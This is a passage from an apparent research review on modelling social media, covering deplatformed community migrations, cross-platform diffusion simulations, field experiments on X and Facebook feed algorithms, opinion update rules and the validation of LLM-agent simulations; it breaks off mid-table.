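*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting in February 2020, and had banned r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates", in November 2017.

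| 120 days before → 120 days after | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Users who posted | 80,002 → 38,510 | 18,088 → 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million → 2.67 million | 358,000 → 411,000 |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for trends, the move immediately cut daily posts by 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and by 73% for Incels. The four-month totals in the table fell only a little, even though both communities lost most of their people. This is partly because Incels had been growing before its ban and activity on The_Donald picked up again during the protests of mid-2020.

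The study found 8,651 usernames on both r/The_Donald and its new site. These users had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit, compared with 37 for all members, but they typically posted about 43% less after the move. A simulation that moves a random tenth of a banned community will therefore move too little activity, and one that leaves the movers' activity unchanged will overstate how much they post on the new site.

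Toxicity rose only in The_Donald's posts about its favourite targets, such as Democrats. The proportion of these posts that software rated as toxic jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. The increase then shrank at a rate that would have erased it in about five months. Incels showed no significant change.

Other banned communities went to Voat, a lightly moderated copy of Reddit that closed in December 2020. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in the matching Voat communities for 90 days before and after each ban. The count rose from 180 to 46,750 for FatPeopleHate, banned in 2015, and from 3,727 to 36,051 for the QAnon community GreatAwakening, banned in 2018. Talk of moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6% of the FatPeopleHate material, so using it to measure migration would have wrongly shown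 migration falling. Keyword searches for such talk were also unreliable, as only 20% of the matches were really about migration. For a third community, CringeAnarchy, activity on Voat began to climb before the ban, so a model that starts migration on the day of the ban can start it too late.

In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) followed six ordinary host communities on Voat, covering subjects such as gaming and technology, through four waves of Reddit bans. Toxicity doubled, although in most months fewer than 5% of newcomers became well connected. The researchers conclude that newcomers changed these communities through numbers rather than by taking over the leading positions.

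Their "newcomers" include everyone who first posted after a ban, whether or not Reddit had banned their community. Some of the rise could also come from milder users leaving, as the core of established users shrank from about 800 to 200. The team's explanation is still plausible because Voat was so much smaller than Reddit. Reddit's r/funny had about 250,000 active users a month, while Voat's version had 43,000 in its whole existence. A simulation should therefore represent migration as an absolute number of people, because a group too small to notice on Reddit could overwhelm Voat.

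### A simulation of Twitter and Reddit together

Murdock, Carley and Yağan (2024), in *An agent-based model of cross-platform information diffusion and moderation*, put all this into one model with 1,000 users. On its Twitter, people see posts from accounts they follow, and the platform moderates centrally. On its Reddit, people see posts from communities they have joined, and each community has its own moderators. Both feeds favour recent and popular posts. Every post carries a piece of true or false information and its author's trust in it, from 0 to 1. After reading a post about something they already know, a user updates their own trust:

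new trust = 0.95 × old trust + 0.05 × trust expressed in the post

A user can be on only one of the two platforms at a time but keeps the same knowledge and trust on both. Each time a platform removes a user's post or blocks them from posting, the user may move some of their future visits to the other platform.

Murdock and colleagues compared simulations with moderation on neither platform, only on Twitter, only on Reddit, and on both. They combined each setting with three starting points: no committed spreaders, 50 on Reddit, or 50 on Twitter. In each group of 50, 25 spread true information and 25 spread false information. They ran each of the 12 combinations 75 times, and each run covered two simulated weeks.

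At first no ordinary user belonged to both platforms. Moderating both left people better informed, but moderating only one mostly made the other worse. The worst case was moderating only Reddit when the spreaders of falsehoods started there. They moved to Twitter, false items made up 55.8% of its posts, and awareness of false information across the two platforms ended higher than with no moderation at all. Moderating only Twitter did less harm to Reddit because information spreads more slowly on Reddit. In separate runs, the most successful tenth of items reached 40–60% of Twitter users within a day but only 10–35% of Reddit users.

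When half of the ordinary users were on both platforms, most users became better informed, because true information could cross between the platforms too. The main exception was Reddit's users when Reddit moderated, since spreaders of false information could still reach them through people who also used Twitter. The results were similar when only 20% of users were on both.

The design exaggerates the harm from one-sided moderation. Moderators target false posts, so users who spread true posts stay and only those who spread false ones move to the other platform. Users who switch also stay as active as before, whereas the real communities lost half or more of their users. If a post gets 2 shares on the platform that bans its author and 5 on the new one, the move increases total spread only if the author keeps more than 2/5 of their activity. However, the simulated migrants bring no followers,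 which could understate the harm.

Neither feed recommends posts from outside a user's network or communities, so the model's Twitter does not represent today's X well. The team checked its Twitter and Reddit separately against real data, which does not test the movement between them. According to *If It Looks Like a User*, which simulates bans on Italian Twitter, researchers rarely check existing simulators against the outcomes of real interventions.

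### When a constant inflow is enough

A steady supply of outside posts can sometimes replace a second platform, which takes a lot of work to model. *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks* (2012) used a complete month of Twitter data and attributed 29% of the information volume to sources outside the network. If 30 outside posts arrive each round and each share leads to an average of 0.8 further shares (R = 0.8), the platform settles at 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 shares a round.

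Treating the inflow from another platform as constant works if the inflow is steady and the modelled platform sends little back. If B gets a regular supply of fresh material and each share on A causes only 0.01 shares on B instead of 0.3, halving A's internal spread reduces the inflow from B by about 5%, so assuming a constant inflow does little harm. If a share on either platform causes 0.3 shares on the other, the assumption fails, because the true spread grows by 10% a round while the model settles at a fixed level.

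A constant inflow would miss the surge in the Springfield rumour, which went from 1,100 posts on X to more than 9,000 in a day. The modeller could instead feed in the recorded daily number of outside posts, unless the simulation is meant to test a change that would alter those numbers. Examples are a ban that sends users elsewhere and a new rule on one platform that reduces the links its users post on another. Studying either change requires including the second platform in the model.

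## Linking what people see to what they think

A simulation can correctly reproduce everything people see and still get their opinions wrong, so its rule for updating opinions needs separate evidence. In field experiments, some large changes to people's feeds did not affect their opinions, while some smaller changes did.

For example, suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, and a person gives 50% of the weight to their initial opinion, 40% to friends, family and other media, and 10% to their feed. If the platform changes the feed enough to move its average opinion from 0.5 to 0.7, the person's opinion moves by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is about the smallest shift that Liu and colleagues could reliably detect in their YouTube experiments.

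Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* gives a similar explanation. Most people's attitudes on issues they consider important are fairly stable, so temporarily changing one source of information while the others stay the same often has no measurable effect. Politics is also a small part of what most people see. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that most of what US Facebook users saw in 2020 came from like-minded sources, but only a small fraction of it was political information or news.

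### The field experiment on X

The best evidence on how X's own algorithm affects opinion comes from *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. The polling company YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month. The researchers surveyed them, randomly assigned each to the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them again. Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

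Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% the chronological one. Participants were assigned a feed regardless of which one they had been using, so about half of each group had to switch. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately. The estimate for turning it on comes from a fairly small group of 1,206 people, of whom 580 switched.

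Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The table gives the average difference between each person's two feeds. A post can fall into more than one category.

| Posts | Share of chronological feed | Difference in algorithmic feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | +2.9 points | 1.20 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | +1.0 point | 1.03 |
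| From political activists | 21.5% | +5.9 points | 1.27 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | +9.1 points | 1.21 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | −15.5 points | 0.42 |

The posts in the algorithmic feed also had more likes, 13,212 on average compared with 2,781. This almost fivefold difference does not measure amplification, because a post's likes come from everybody on the platform and X tends to pick posts that are already popular. Suppose that posts from followed accounts have 100 likes each, and that X fills half of a user's feed with strangers' posts that have 10,000 each. The average rises fiftyfold, from 100 to 5,050, but the only change for the followed accounts is that they lose half of their exposure to this user.

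Posts in a chronological feed are also newer, so they have had less time to collect likes. The size of the gap depends on the statistic used. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one, a ratio of 23. Like counts therefore show that X selects popular posts, but a modeller should not use them to set the number of viewers per share.

### What changed and what did not

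After the seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on gave more conservative answers about policy priorities and current events than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The difference on an index of all these questions was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move somebody from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The next table shows some raw percentages for all four groups.

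| | Chronological throughout | Turned algorithm on | Algorithm throughout | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

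Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved an estimated 0.02 in the conservative direction. The p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a full reversal of 0.12 is very unlikely.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Because the feed can shift views on issues within weeks but apparently can't shift party loyalty, a simulation needs at least two numbers for each user's politics, one for issue views and one for party loyalty.

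Opinions also didn't shift most where exposure changed most. With the algorithm on, the conservative share of political posts was 72% higher for Democrats (9.3% instead of 5.4%) and 3% higher for Republicans and independents (54.2% instead of 52.4%), yet the shift in attitudes came almost entirely from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If this difference is real, an update rule that gives every conservative post the same effect on every reader will shift the wrong people's opinions. Bounded confidence would do better, because it lets Democrats ignore posts that are far from their own views.

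It is also unclear which posts caused the shift. Somebody who reads 100 posts a day reads 4,900 in seven weeks, and the algorithm shows this person about 142 more conservative posts and 760 fewer posts from news outlets. If the conservative posts caused the shift, each one moved its reader by about 0.0008 standard deviations. If the missing news posts caused it, each accounts for about 0.00016 standard deviations. Both explanations fit the experiment, but they have different implications for changing the feed. If X restored the news posts without changing the number of conservative posts, the shift would remain under the first explanation and disappear under the second.

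### Why turning the algorithm off did so little

The simplest update rules predict the wrong result here. Under DeGroot averaging or the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with fixed weights, the difference a feed makes over seven weeks does not depend on a person's starting opinion, so if turning the algorithm on adds 0.12, turning it off should subtract 0.12. Either the change in exposure was not symmetrical or the two groups respond differently.

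Gauthier and colleagues propose that the exposure was not symmetrical because the algorithm changes whom people follow. People who turned it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. People who turned it off kept following the same accounts, including any they had found through the algorithm, so they still saw their posts in the chronological feed.

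The saved feeds support this. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained 9.0 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had kept it off throughout (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). The estimate is imprecise, but it is about three times the 2.9-point difference between one person's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Audits that compare one user's two feeds miss this part of the algorithm's effect.

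Lasting follows explain why the shift persists better than they explain why it happened. Turning the algorithm on raised the percentage of people who followed any conservative account by only 3.7 points. If only these people had changed their views, they would have had to move by more than three standard deviations each to produce the average shift of 0.12 standard deviations. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, but much of the initial effect probably came from posts that the algorithm showed directly.

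The asymmetry could instead reflect differences between the people in the two groups. Choosing the chronological feed takes some effort, and those who had done so were slightly older, more often college-educated (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not match the groups on unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

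The evidence on follows makes the researchers' explanation more likely, but nobody has tested it directly, since no participant turned the algorithm on and then off again. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign new accounts to one of the feeds, wait, and then switch half of each group. Until someone runs it, a modeller can simulate both explanations. In one version, everybody has the same update rule and the algorithm creates follows that remain after it is turned off. In the other, follows stay fixed and users of the default feed are harder to influence. If the platform made the chronological feed the default, the first version would predict less conservative views among people who join afterwards, while the second would predict little change among the kind of people who accept defaults.

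### The Meta experiments and the dispute over their timing

Nearly all the earlier evidence came from turning algorithms off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their issue polarization, affective polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

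A companion experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. They saw more from sources on the other side and less uvncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on eight attitude measures the researchers had specified in advance. A third experiment reduced reshared posts, and the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* lists all three experiments as having left political attitudes unchanged.

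If Gauthier and colleagues are right that people keep following accounts an algorithm led them to, these results do not rule out an effect of Facebook's algorithm on opinion. The participants had used Facebook for years, and changing the order of posts did not change their friends or the pages they followed.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised the separate objection that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ordinary Facebook feed, the control condition, during the chronological-feed experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the experiment.

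A rough correction shows how much this could matter. In the experiment, the algorithmic feed had 59.1 units of untrustworthy content for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes removed 24% of the untrustworthy content that the algorithm would otherwise have shown, the usual figure would be 59.1/0.76 = 78. The algorithm would then normally show 22% less than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This probably overcorrects, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the drop. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

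Guess and colleagues replied in a letter that *Science* published alongside the criticism. They had acknowledged in their original paper that another ranking system might have given different results. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

The criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes. If the emergency changes made the two feeds differ more than usual in untrustworthy content, an effect of that content on attitudes should have been easier to find, and the experiment found none. But the changes may also have made the ordinary feed less inflammatory than normal, in which case the experiment would have missed the benefit of leaving it. A modeller can still use the null result, but only as evidence about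 Facebook's feed in late 2020.

### Changing which political posts people see

Replacing one whole feed with another changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of post. Their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, covered 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw in the first three days, when the extension changed nothing.

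For the next seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one treatment group, which cut exposure to them by 91%. It added hostile posts to the feeds of another, which raised exposure by 23%. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79).

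These effects are about equal, even though the cut removed nearly 10% of the feed and the increase added only about 2.4%. Each added post therefore seems to have had more than four times the effect of each removed one. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance, but it could also arise because the extension removed hostile posts from both sides and added only those that matched the user's own politics. An update rule for party feelings may therefore need a separate effect for hostile posts from a user's own side.

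Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants the day after the treatment ended and did not test whether the effect lasted. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment, lasting six months around the 2024 election. They gave 9,386 people either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives across Facebook, Reddit and X. The alternatives included promoting constructive posts, demoting toxic ones and adding news from reliable outlets. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in how warmly people felt toward the two parties by 1.5 degrees.

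The extension worked only on desktop computers, and participants kept using unchanged feeds on their phones, so changing everything people see could have a larger effect.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm turned on | 7 weeks | Issue views 0.12 SD more conservative, party feelings unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm turned off | 7 weeks | None detected |
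| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms turned off | 3 months | None detected |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook* | A third less like-minded content | During the 2020 election | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer or 23% more hostile posts on X | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | 6 months | Gap in warmth 1.5 degrees narrower |

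In these experiments, the kind of posts that changed seems to have mattered more than how much the feed changed. One ranking in the long experiment added reliable news until it made up as much as 15% of the feed. It was one of two rankings that individually produced a statistically significant reduction in affective polarization. X's algorithm removes a similar share of news, but this had no detectable effect on party feelings. The difference may be because the added news came from outlets chosen for accuracy and political balance.

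### Extrapolating from seven weeks to a year

Simulations often cover longer periods than experiments do. A year contains 52/7 = 7.43 seven-week periods. If X's algorithm added another 0.12 standard deviations in each, the shift after a year would be 0.89 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to the 81st percentile. At the two ends of the confidence interval, the shift would be 0.30 or 1.56 standard deviations.

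That calculation assumes that nothing pulls people back. In the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, attachment to first opinions does. Let g be the weight that a person puts on their first opinion in each seven-week period, and let the rest go to their present opinion plus a constant push from the feed. If d(t) is the shift after t periods, and the first period produces a shift of 0.12, then:

d(t+1) = (1 − g) × d(t) + 0.12

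The shift stops growing once the amount lost in each period, g × d, equals the 0.12 gained. Its upper limit is therefore 0.12/g.

| Attachment g | Shift after 7 weeks | After a year | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.89 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

All four rows fit the experiment equally well, because Gauthier and colleagues measured the shift only once. Another survey after 14 weeks would help to choose between them. The shift should then be 0.24 if g is 0, 0.21 if it is 0.25 and 0.18 if it is 0.5. But these values differ by less than the experiment's margin of error, about 0.09 either way, so the survey would need many more people.

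Some indirect evidence suggests that the shift levels off early. Many of the people who had the algorithm throughout had presumably used it for years, yet they answered much like people who had used it for only seven weeks. For example, 41.0% of the long-time users and 40.9% of the new ones expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment. If the effect simply accumulated, the long-time users should have been far more conservative. People were not randomly assigned to these two histories, so other differences between the groups could hide some accumulation, but hardly several standard deviations of it.

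The experiments on party feelings also show no sign of steady growth. At 2.11 degrees per week, the change from one week of fewer hostile posts would have reached about 30 degrees after 14 weeks. Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 degrees after at least that long. The comparison is loose because their rankings were milder and they measured the gap between the parties. They suspect they measured the settled effect, since users typically adjust to a changed platform within about three months.

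The long-run value is still unknown. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades with time. The limit of 0.12/g holds only while the push stays constant. The push could grow as people follow more conservative accounts or as their friends' opinions shift, and it could shrink if they get bored with politics. X has also changed its algorithm several times since 2023. A modeller who needs a one-year forecast should report it for several values of g, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.5, and leave out g = 0.

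### Moving toward opposing views or away from them

So far the feed has pushed everyone in the same direction. Predicting polarization also requires knowing how people respond to opposing views, and the choice of update rule can reverse the prediction. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) compares two families of models that make opposite predictions about personalization, which means showing people more of what they already like or agree with.

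In reinforcement models, people exchange arguments. A like-minded person gives someone new reasons for what they already believe, which makes them more extreme, while an opponent gives them reasons against it, which makes them more moderate. Personalization increases contact between like-minded people, so it raises polarization. In rejection models, people move toward the average opinion of those whose views are fairly close to their own and away from those whose views are very different. Personalization lowers polarization in these models because it keeps people from meeting those who would push them away. The most extreme users mostly meet others who are slightly less extreme, so they gradually become more moderate.

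A small example shows the reversal. Suppose two camps oppose each other and each user sees ten posts. Under reinforcement, a like-minded post moves the user 0.02 outward and an opposing post moves the user 0.02 inward. Under rejection, a like-minded post has no effect, since everyone in a camp already agrees, and an opposing post moves the user 0.02 outward.

| Feed | Outward movement under reinforcement | Outward movement under rejection |
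|---|---|---|
| 5 like-minded posts, 5 opposing | 0 | 0.10 |
| 8 like-minded posts, 2 opposing | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Personalizing the feed increases the outward movement by 0.12 under one rule and reduces it by 0.06 under the other. Exposures are identical under both rules, so data on what people see cannot show which prediction is right.

Experiments on people have not settled how what they see affects their opinions. Keijzer and Mäs describe a field experiment in which content from the other side reduced hostility toward that side without changing political opinions, and another in which people who saw strongly opposing content became more extreme. There is good evidence that arguments from like-minded people reinforce opinions, but it comes mostly from face-to-face discussion, and short posts may contain few arguments. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts from participants' own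 side made them feel colder toward the other party. This fits reinforcement, though it concerns feelings about a party and not opinions on issues.

The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources cut such content by a third, which is close to going from eight like-minded posts in ten to five. This should make users more moderate under reinforcement and more extreme under rejection, but neither happened. The result does not rule out either model, because both effects may be too weak to matter over a few months, or they could cancel out. With the numbers in the example, the average change would be zero if a third of people followed the reinforcement rule and two thirds the rejection rule. Such a mixture could still be detected, because changes in opinion would vary more among the treated users than in the control group.

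Keijzer and Mäs add that the average effect of small changes may not predict the effect of larger ones. In some models, slight increases in contact with like-minded people have almost no effect until one of them splits the whole population into opposing camps. Every experiment described here changed the feeds of only a small fraction of a platform's users, and most of their friends kept their old feeds, so none could have detected such a tipping point. A simulation can look for one, but the result will depend on the update rule. Anyone who uses a simulation to argue that personalization divides people, or that it doesn't, should therefore run it under both rules and report whether the conclusion holds.

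## Testing the completed model

A model with a ranked feed, moderators, a second platform and an update rule has so many adjustable parameters that its builder can usually make it fit some data. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review of simulations with LLM agents, found that researchers still do too little to validate their models against outside evidence.

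The modeller should first check that simulated users see what real users see, because a model that shows people the wrong posts can pass the later tests only by luck. The modeller should then check that the model reproduces an experiment not used in calibration. After that, it makes sense to switch parts off to learn what each contributes, and to vary the uncertain parameters and report the range of results.

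### Exposure before opinion

Total views are the easiest measure to match and the least informative. Suppose a post gets 900 views from the author's own side and 100 from the other side. A model that gives it 500 views from each side matches the total of 1,000. But under the reinforcement rule, a feed of posts with the real split makes people more extreme, while a feed with the simulated split leaves their opinions unchanged.

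A better test compares the simulated feed with an audit on several measures, for both the algorithmic feed and the baseline feed. In the early 2023 data from X, for example, the algorithm made exposure more concentrated but less sorted by party. A simulated ranker that increases both concentration and sorting fails this test, even if it matches total views closely. Measures that the modeller used to set the ranker's strength can't also be used to test the ranker.

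### An experiment left out of calibration

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues is a good test of the completed model because turning the algorithm on changed opinions, while turning it off had little effect. The model should reproduce both results without having been fitted to either.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) mentions a two-stage protocol for LLM agents, in which researchers first reproduce known experiments and then predict new results. The second stage is a harder test because a language model's training data may include the published findings of famous experiments.

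Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, simulated a famous Facebook experiment on 61 million people that Bond and colleagues published in 2012. Facebook had shown some users a plain reminder to vote and others one that also showed which of their friends had voted. The simulation gave similar messages to about 20,000 agents with census profiles and a real Twitter follow network. As on Facebook, the message about friends clearly raised turnout. The plain reminder had no significant effect in three of the five repetitions.

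| | Facebook | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the message about friends on turnout | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Effect through other people, per unit of direct effect | 4.7 | 0.4 |

The direct effect was ten times too large, and the relative effect through other people was about twelve times too small. Shirani and Bayati point out that their agents could see the message repeatedly over 30 rounds, while Facebook's users saw it on a single day, and that the agents never met anyone offline. These explanations are reasonable, but the error in the effect through other people is serious for anyone modelling a platform, because such a model needs to get influence between users right.

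### A closer match, on an easier test

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. GPT-4o mini played all 13,835 agents, each with a name, age, gender and level of education. At each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow. The program left some feeds alone and changed the others in one of four ways.

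| Feed | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added at random places | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added at random places | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added under celebrities' names | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added in first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues compared the second and third rows with a 2024 YouTube experiment on people by Yu and colleagues. In that experiment, a 12-point rise in the news share of recommendations produced a 16.3-point rise in the news share of viewing, or 1.36 points for each point of exposure. The agents' ratio was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

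This apparent close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that picked posts at random would score exactly 1. The news share of its actions would rise by as much as the news share of its feed. The agents' score also fell as the dose rose. The human dose of 12 points was closer to the 9.9 points for agents who got four posts than to the 4.9 points for those who got two, so the four-post score of 1.11 is the fairer comparison.

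The human figure is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues had reported a rise in exposure of 8.73 points, which would make the human figure 1.87 instead of 1.36. Li and colleagues had a good reason to recalculate, since they wanted to measure exposure and viewing in the same way over the same days. But a target that varies this much with the calculation is a poor guide to whether 1.33 or 1.11 is the better result.

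No comparison with humans is available for the largest effect, which came from putting news at the top. In the unmodified feed, agents reacted to 85% of the posts in first place and to 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. They reacted to news in first place about as often as to other posts there. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas a language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may favour the beginning for a different reason. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect. A modeller could avoid the problem by using the program to set how far each user scrolls, then giving the agent only those posts, in random order.

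Predicting the direction of an effect correctly is weak evidence for a model, because a coin toss would be right half the time. That is true even when the result is one few people would have guessed, such as that adding news to a feed reduces engagement with news. Putting several interventions in the right order by their effects is harder. Four interventions have 24 possible orders, so a model has about a 4% chance of getting the whole order right by luck. Stray and colleagues' six-month trial of five alternative rankings could provide such a test, although its effects were so small that their true order is uncertain.

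### Personas that create polarization

LLM agents can also reproduce a familiar pattern for the wrong reason. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, October 2026) reused the simulated network from *Can We Fix Social Media?* with 500 agents, 5,000 steps and ten runs per condition. The personas came from a survey that asks people to rate how warmly they feel toward parties, politicians and groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The program turned a score of 90 or more into "You love" and one of 10 or less into "You hate".

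Michailidis and colleagues first removed these sentences, then also the one about party identity, and finally also the one about the last vote. The agents kept their demographics, their ideology (such as "slightly liberal") and the issues they cared about, and the rest of the simulation stayed the same.

| Removed from the persona | Gap in warmth between own party and the other | Follows across party lines |
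|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points wider than in the survey | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | About the same as in the survey | Almost none |
| Also party identity | Narrower than in the survey | Republicans near the real rate |
| Also past vote | Narrower than in the survey | Democrats near the real rate |

The real rate, 21.5%, comes from a study of US legislators on Twitter, who are not typical users, so it is only a rough benchmark. No version of the persona matched all the benchmarks. The version that reproduced feelings correctly had the wrong network, so a researcher who checked only feelings would have wrongly concluded that the model worked. Removing the same sentences from the public biographies that agents see of each other changed little, so the agents were mostly responding to their own instructions.

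This weakens Larooij and Törnberg's simulation as evidence for leaving platforms out. Its echo chambers survived nearly every change to the feed, but its personas contained the same kind of sentences. An agent told that it hates the other side will probably ignore that side's posts whatever the feed shows, and the feed will then appear not to matter. Repeating the six reforms with the reduced personas would show how much of the result depends on the wording. This problem doesn't affect the evidence from simulations that don't use language models, such as Törnberg's model of users who move between communities.

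Other simulations err in the opposite direction. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, notes that simulated discussions often drift toward consensus, mainly because developers train the models to be helpful assistants. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports that most studies of the question find less variety in LLM agents' behaviour than in people's. The direction of the error depends on the prompt and the model, so no standard correction will fix it.

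### PolicySim

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to make the agents in *PolicySim* more realistic by training a small language model on the behaviour of real Twitter users. They then used a learning algorithm to search for better recommendation and exposure policies inside the simulation.

The trained agents predicted users' actions, such as posting or retweeting, with 65.6% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for the same model without the training and 36.1% for random choice. The standard deviations over five runs were 20 points with the training and 27 without it, so the gain from training could easily be due to chance. To test opinions, Huang and colleagues fed the simulation news about abortion law. The average stance fell and then rose, as they expected, but they did not compare this path with polls. They also used language models to infer the agents' stances and rate how realistic the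 agents were. None of these checks shows how real people respond to a changed feed, which is what the simulation is for.

The best policy raised the share of interactions between opposing camps from 4% to 56%. Part of this large gain could reflect flaws in the simulation, because the algorithm was rewarded for whatever worked on the simulated users, even if it relied on quirks that real users lack. The sampled Twitter network also had only 302 follow links among 924 users, so agents probably got most of each other's posts through the recommender. That would make the recommender look more powerful than it is on a platform where people follow hundreds of accounts.

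### Switching parts off together

Once a model has passed the tests of exposure and experiment, the modeller can turn to ablation. Switching off one part at a time is not enough. Suppose R is 0.5 without any platform effects, ranking multiplies it by 1.4, and cross-platform diffusion multiplies it by 1.3.

| | R | Mean cascade, 1/(1 − R) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Ranking only | 0.70 | 3.3 |
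| Cross-platform diffusion only | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| Both | 0.91 | 11.1 |

Ranking alone adds 1.3 shares and diffusion alone adds 0.9, so adding the separate gains gives a predicted mean of 4.2 with both. The actual mean is 11.1, because each effect multiplies R and the mean cascade size rises steeply as R approaches 1.

Removing one part at a time from the full model misleads in the other direction. The mean falls by 74% without ranking and by 70% without diffusion. These percentages can't be shares of the total spread, because they add up to 144%.

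Four parts, each on or off, can be combined in 16 ways. The next table gives the mean cascade for each combination, assuming that recommendation multiplies R by 1.05 and moderation multiplies it by 0.8.

| | No recommendation or moderation | Recommendation | Moderation | Recommendation and moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
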